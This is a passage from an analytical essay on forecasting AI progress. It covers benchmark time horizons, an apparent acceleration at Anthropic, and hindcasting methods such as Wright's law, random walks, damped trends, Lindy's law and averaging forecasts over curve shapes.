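Both results can be true because extra computing time usually brings smaller gains as a project goes on. Near the expert's final score, a slightly better model can therefore save a lot of time. The invented example below shows this effect for a model whose final score doubles every 14.6 months. The compute multiplier is the expert's time to reach the model's final score divided by 40 hours.

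| Model's final score (expert = 1) | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since the first model | 0 | 14.6 | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.1 |
| Hours the expert needed for that score | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Compute multiplier | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The compute multiplier takes 14.6 months to double once, then doubles three more times in 7.5 months. Final scores improve at a constant rate throughout, and the apparent break comes from the shape of the expert's learning curve. We do not know whether TasteVal's learning curves look like this, but the example shows that one measure can break sharply without models starting to improve faster.

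The acceleration in the compute multiplier could still matter to a company that is short of chips, because such a company cares how much computing time its researchers need. Gains on that measure became much larger, while the quality of the final results improved at a steady pace.

Faster growth in general capability does not explain the break in the compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the multiplier against the ECI, a measure of general capability, instead of time. It doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. If all abilities had started improving faster together, this plot should have shown no break. Either experimental skill began to improve faster than general capability, or the multiplier became more sensitive as models approached expert level.

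The benchmark is also small. Models' results often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any model's score. They checked 540 of the models' solutions for new ideas. Most of the better solutions combined or adapted known methods, and none contained an important component that was new to the literature.

### Comparing the explanations

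Targeted training could have produced much of the measured acceleration. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public and that most of the tasks lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning problems. A developer could generate similar examples or buy them from a contractor. Models trained on them would make real progress on such tasks, but the trend would exaggerate their progress elsewhere. Time horizons also depend on the kind of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

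The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this explanation, as does METR's warning that AECI measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate Anthropic's broader progress. TasteVal tested on a small scale whether easy scoring matters. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks from two models released eight months apart. The compute multiplier fell by about half for each model, so the newer one kept most of its lead. This is some evidence that the newer model's gains did not depend on having a clear score to optimise, but with so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

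Targeted training explains the 2024 break better than the one in late 2025. Developers were already training heavily on mathematics and programming by early 2025, so to produce a second acceleration they would have had to increase this training considerably or become better at it. AI assistance could have helped them do that, for instance by writing tasks and checking answers, so targeted training and AI-assisted research could both be part of the explanation.

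Measurement problems could bend a trend without any change in the models. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less certain. METR also noted that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would raise the ratio of current to earlier growth even if the current rate is ordinary. These problems affect the size of Anthropic's acceleration more than the evidence for the 2024 break, which appeared under all four of Epoch AI's ways of preparing the data.

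A real acceleration at Anthropic seems more likely than not, because METR reached that conclusion after seeing much more than it could publish. The evidence that the whole frontier sped up again in late 2025 is much weaker.

New models should make it easier to tell a jump from a change in slope. If Mythos Preview was only a jump, Anthropic's best AECI score should rise by about 14 points over the next year. It should rise by about 22 points under dprkay's combination of a jump and a steeper slope, and by about 29 on METR's trend. Record-setting models have typically scored within 1 or 2 points of Epoch AI's line. If Anthropic's models stay as close to their trend, it should be possible to tell the highest of these forecasts from the lowest within a few months.

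## Forecast errors and how to state uncertainty

One correct forecast for Anthropic's models would be weak evidence that the method behind it is reliable. Researchers use hindcasting to find out how large a method's errors usually are. They pick a past date, fit the method to the data available then, and compare its forecasts with what happened next.

### Moore's law, Wright's law and their rivals

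Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They compared six rules. In the general form of Moore's law, cost $c$ falls at a constant rate over time $t$. In Wright's law, proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever cumulative production $x$ doubles:

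$$\text{Moore: } \ln c=a-bt,\qquad \text{Wright: } \ln c=a-w\ln x$$

A third rule, Goddard's, uses annual production, so it attributes falling costs to economies of scale rather than experience. The other three are a lagged version of Wright's law and two combinations of the simpler rules.

Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse over short periods. The combination of Wright's and Goddard's rules did worse over long periods, probably because its extra parameter let it fit noise. Nordhaus's combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

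The two leading laws nearly tied for a reason Devendra Sahal had suggested decades earlier. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate $g$, they give the same forecast, with $w=b/g$. Suppose cost falls 10% a year while cumulative production grows 20% a year. Then $w$ is 0.58, and each doubling of production cuts cost by a third. The laws disagree only if production growth changes. If it drops to 5% a year, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by just 2.8% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10%. In nearly all of the 62 cases, production had grown roughly exponentially, so the data could hardly distinguish the two laws.

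A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction, so agreement between the two should give a forecaster little reassurance.

Forecast error depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the forecasting rule. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the typical error, which grows from a factor of two in 2020 to about five in 2030. They are not confidence intervals, so a cost outside them would not be surprising.

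### A random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues extended fitted lines, which can start far from the latest measurement. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest measurement instead and treated progress as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Each shock shifts every later value, whereas in a regression on time, a deviation from the trend in one year has no effect on the next.

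To forecast $h$ years ahead, the forecaster adds $h$ times the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. The error has two parts:

- Future shocks accumulate. If they are independent, their variances add up to $hK^2$.
- The estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of $m$ changes has variance $K^2/m$, and the forecast multiplies this error by $h$, which gives a variance of $h^2K^2/m$.

The total is

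$$K^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

Because the forecaster also has to estimate $K$, the expected squared error, measured relative to that estimate, is multiplied by $(m-1)/(m-3)$. This factor is 2 when $m$ is 5 but close to 1 for long series. The errors below are for $K=0.1$ and ten past changes, and they leave this factor out.

| Years ahead ($h$) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future shocks ($h$) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
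| Error in the drift ($h^2/m$) | 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of the forecast error | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| As a factor | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.56 | 2.17 |

In short-range forecasts, nearly all the uncertainty comes from future shocks. Error in the estimated drift contributes just as much once the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that it contributes more.

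Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. The squared errors grew with $h$ much as predicted but were about twice the predicted size, apparently because shocks in neighbouring years are positively correlated. When Farmer and Lafond added a correlation parameter, $\theta$, and set it to 0.63, the model matched the size of the errors across all 20 years. However, they chose that value to match the errors, and the average of the estimates from individual technologies was only 0.25.

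The test also benefited from hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. One of them was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out.

Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The yearly scatter $K$ was roughly 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly improvement, both in natural logarithms. Milk production improved by 0.02 a year with a scatter of 0.02, while transistors improved by 0.50 a year with a scatter of 0.24. An error margin estimated from slow technologies would be far too narrow for a fast one.

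From 33 yearly changes in solar module prices, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a $K$ of 0.15. Starting at $0.82 a watt in 2013, the central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15. Without correlated shocks, the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.76 in log price, and the chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 1%. With correlated shocks ($\theta$ = 0.63), the standard deviation rises to 1.03 and the chance to 5%, and the 95% range runs from $0.02 to $1.13 a watt.

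### Levelling off too soon and too late

Hindcasts of cost trends don't capture the error forecasters add when they overrule the trend. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra of the solar projections in the World Energy Outlook, the yearly report of the International Energy Agency. Edition after edition projected that yearly solar installations would level off almost at once, but they kept growing. The agency calls these projections scenarios based on given policies, not forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts. Projecting flat yearly installations when they are in fact growing causes a large error in the total. If installations start at 1 a year and grow by 30% annually, they add up to about 55 over the next ten years, compared with 10 if they stay flat.

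The essay finds the same pattern in United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. The projections repeatedly leveled off before the actual rates did. Errors in the opposite direction are just as easy to find.

| Quantity | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Solar installations | Growth would stop | Growth continued |
| Birth rates in some countries | The decline would slow | The decline continued for years |
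| Cost of US nuclear power | Experts' forecasts over several decades | About three times the forecasts |
| Processor speed, 2003 to 2018 | 530-fold growth on the old trend | Ninefold growth |
| Airspeed record, 1976 to 2026 | 28,000 km/h on the old trend | 3,530 km/h |

The nuclear figure comes from Farmer and Lafond, who cite it as a warning about expert opinion. The last two rows are trends extended with hindsight, not published forecasts. All five cases are famous or striking failures, so the table can't show which error is more common.

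Forecasting competitions provide a less selective test, though of mostly economic and business data. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed the damped trend in 1985. It shrinks the expected growth by a constant factor $\phi$ each period:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t+(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_t$$

where $\ell_t$ is the latest smoothed level and $b_t$ the latest growth per period. If $\phi$ is 0.9, ten periods bring only 5.9 periods' worth of growth at the current rate, and the total can never exceed 9. In the M3 competition, which Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported in 2000, the damped trend was more accurate on average than the same method without damping across 3,003 series.

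Those forecasts extended at most six years ahead, and business series have weaker trends than improving technologies. The closest evidence for technology comes from Farmer and Lafond, who found no significant bias in undamped forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few of their series were long enough to test this. A forecaster could reasonably apply weak damping to a 20-year forecast, but strong damping from the first year would repeat the mistake in the solar projections.

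### Cotra's forecast and AI 2027

The record for AI forecasts is much shorter. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. The 20th to 80th percentile range was about 15 to 40 hours.

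The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came weeks later. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra put less weight on the exact number than on the individual results. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people over eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. In 2026, a critic of extrapolating METR's trend added a note to *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, admitting that they, too, had apparently been wrong.

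Cotra's 60% range for the end of the year spanned a factor of 2.7, which was too narrow even for a forecaster who had the trend right. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, a model that already existed, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the corresponding 60% interval spans a factor of about three, which is wider than Cotra's range. A forecast of a measured value has to include measurement error as well as uncertainty about progress.

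Cotra notes that teams usually split a months-long project into smaller pieces, which is hard to do with a one-hour task. If AI agents can also split up long projects, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length. Its time horizon could then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability.

Assessments of *AI 2027* differ widely, depending on what they measure. In November 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, compared it with METR's findings at Anthropic. They concluded that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario, according to statements quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Their conclusion depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speed-up to greater spending and other inputs.

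Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of the METR report. If one report can move a median by three years, the forecast should include a range of many years.

### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite verdict in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He used company data on real research work to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index were 33 and 41 times as long, and the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. He also argues that the gap is widening.

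The main source, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), reports how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Its figures let us check both the level and the growth rate. We placed the two groups of tasks at the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drew METR's logistic curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
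| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for the 80% horizon agrees with Naam's, although Naam raised the reported success rates to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The level is therefore credible, but the growth rate depends on the chosen success rate. The 80% horizon barely moved, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's long-run trend.

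The two diverge because agents improved most on the longest tasks. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, so it reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. The implied 80% horizon also lies far outside the task lengths in the two groups. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer group in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been longer, at 36 minutes, despite the worse result. OpenAI's figures are much better evidence that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work than that the gap is widening.

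The tasks also changed over the period. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes…* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the gain may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. In OpenAI's September report of the same title, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and over half of the successful 4- to 8-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Naam calculated the nine-minute figure from data in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

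Part of the gap is a matter of definition, because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten reduces the gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself had described: a computer scores the answers, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited and few mistakes have serious consequences. METR added in January 2026 that, on one set of paid software jobs, a model's success had no correlation with the price of the job, which should reflect the hours it takes.

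Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had inferred very short timelines from benchmark trends. The chart undermines forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can do in an office. It is weaker evidence against forecasts of the benchmark itself, which METR's later measurements can test directly.

### How long a trend lasts

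In his essay, Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default for trends that nobody understands well. Under this law, a trend's expected remaining life is about as long as it has lasted so far. Counting from 2019, he expects AI's current trend to last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

To derive this, suppose that someone encounters a trend at a random moment in its life. If its age is $a$ and its total lifetime is $T$, the fraction $a/T$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts more than $s$ further years if $T$ is greater than $a+s$, which is the same as $a/T$ being less than $a/(a+s)$. The chance of that is

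$$P(\text{lasts more than } s \text{ further years})=\frac{a}{a+s}.$$

Under this rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years and a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending sooner. The median remaining lifetime is seven years, but the mean is infinite because very long lifetimes remain fairly likely. The 90% range runs from four months to 133 years, so the rule is little help in predicting when the trend will end.

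The 22% figure depends on when the trend began. The essay mentions 2017 as another starting date, which lowers the figure to 18%. If the trend is counted from the change of pace in 2024, it is only about two years old and the figure is about 50%.

The derivation also ignores the trend's known age. It assumes only that a random visitor is equally likely to arrive in either half of any trend, but this forecaster knows that the trend is seven years old. If most such trends last about eight years, this one is nearly over. For a known age, the formula holds only if the forecaster, before learning the trend's age, considers lifetimes of 1 to 10 years as likely as lifetimes of 10 to 100. Under a different assumption, the chance of lasting could be the square of $a/(a+s)$, which is also a Pareto distribution, and the chance of ending within two years would then be 40%.

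Hennessy and Patterson's processor data provide a small test. Their first three growth rates lasted 8, 17 and 8 years, and the next two lasted less than seven. Two of the three that reached seven years ended within the next two years. Three cases prove little, especially since Hennessy and Patterson chose the boundaries between periods, but even this weak comparison uses more information than a trend's age alone. The rule also doesn't indicate whether growth will speed up or slow down when a trend ends.

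### Averaging over curve shapes

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can give each one a weight and combine their forecasts. The weight should reflect both prior knowledge and performance in out-of-sample tests:

$$w_i\propto p_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{nE_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the prior probability of curve $i$, $E_i$ is its root-mean-square error over $n$ independent forecasts, and $\sigma$ is the error to expect from a correct curve.

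An invented measure stands at 1 today and has doubled every six months for 12 years. The yearly scatter is 0.4 doublings, so the random-walk formula gives a standard deviation of 0.77 doublings three years ahead. We use 0.77 for the steady and slowing curves, and 1.2 for the accelerating curve because the forecaster also has to estimate how sharply it bends. We have used each curve to make six forecasts one year ahead, and $\sigma$ is 0.43 doublings.

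| | Steady | Accelerating | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Typical out-of-sample error (doublings) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Final weight | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Central forecast in three years | 64 | 512 | 11 |
| 90% range | 27 to 154 | 130 to 2,000 | 5 to 27 |

The combined forecast has a median of about 83 and a 90% range of 10 to 1,200. That range spans a factor of nearly 120, compared with 6 for the steady curve alone. Disagreement between the curves accounts for almost four fifths of the variance on the logarithmic scale, so better measurements of the past growth rate would hardly narrow the combined range. Averaging the three central forecasts into one line and keeping the steady curve's margin of error would hide most of the uncertainty.

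The weights are also uncertain. The out-of-sample errors are so close that the weights still depend heavily on the priors. If the forecaster had started with 40% on acceleration and 10% on slowing, the bottom of the combined range would be 26 instead of 10. Overlapping forecasts also share errors. If the six tests provide only as much information as three independent ones, the slowing curve's weight rises from 12% to 19%. And all six tests were of one-year-ahead forecasts, when the curves had barely separated. The forecaster should therefore publish the priors, the test errors and each curve's forecast alongside the combined range, so that a reader with different priors can recalculate it.
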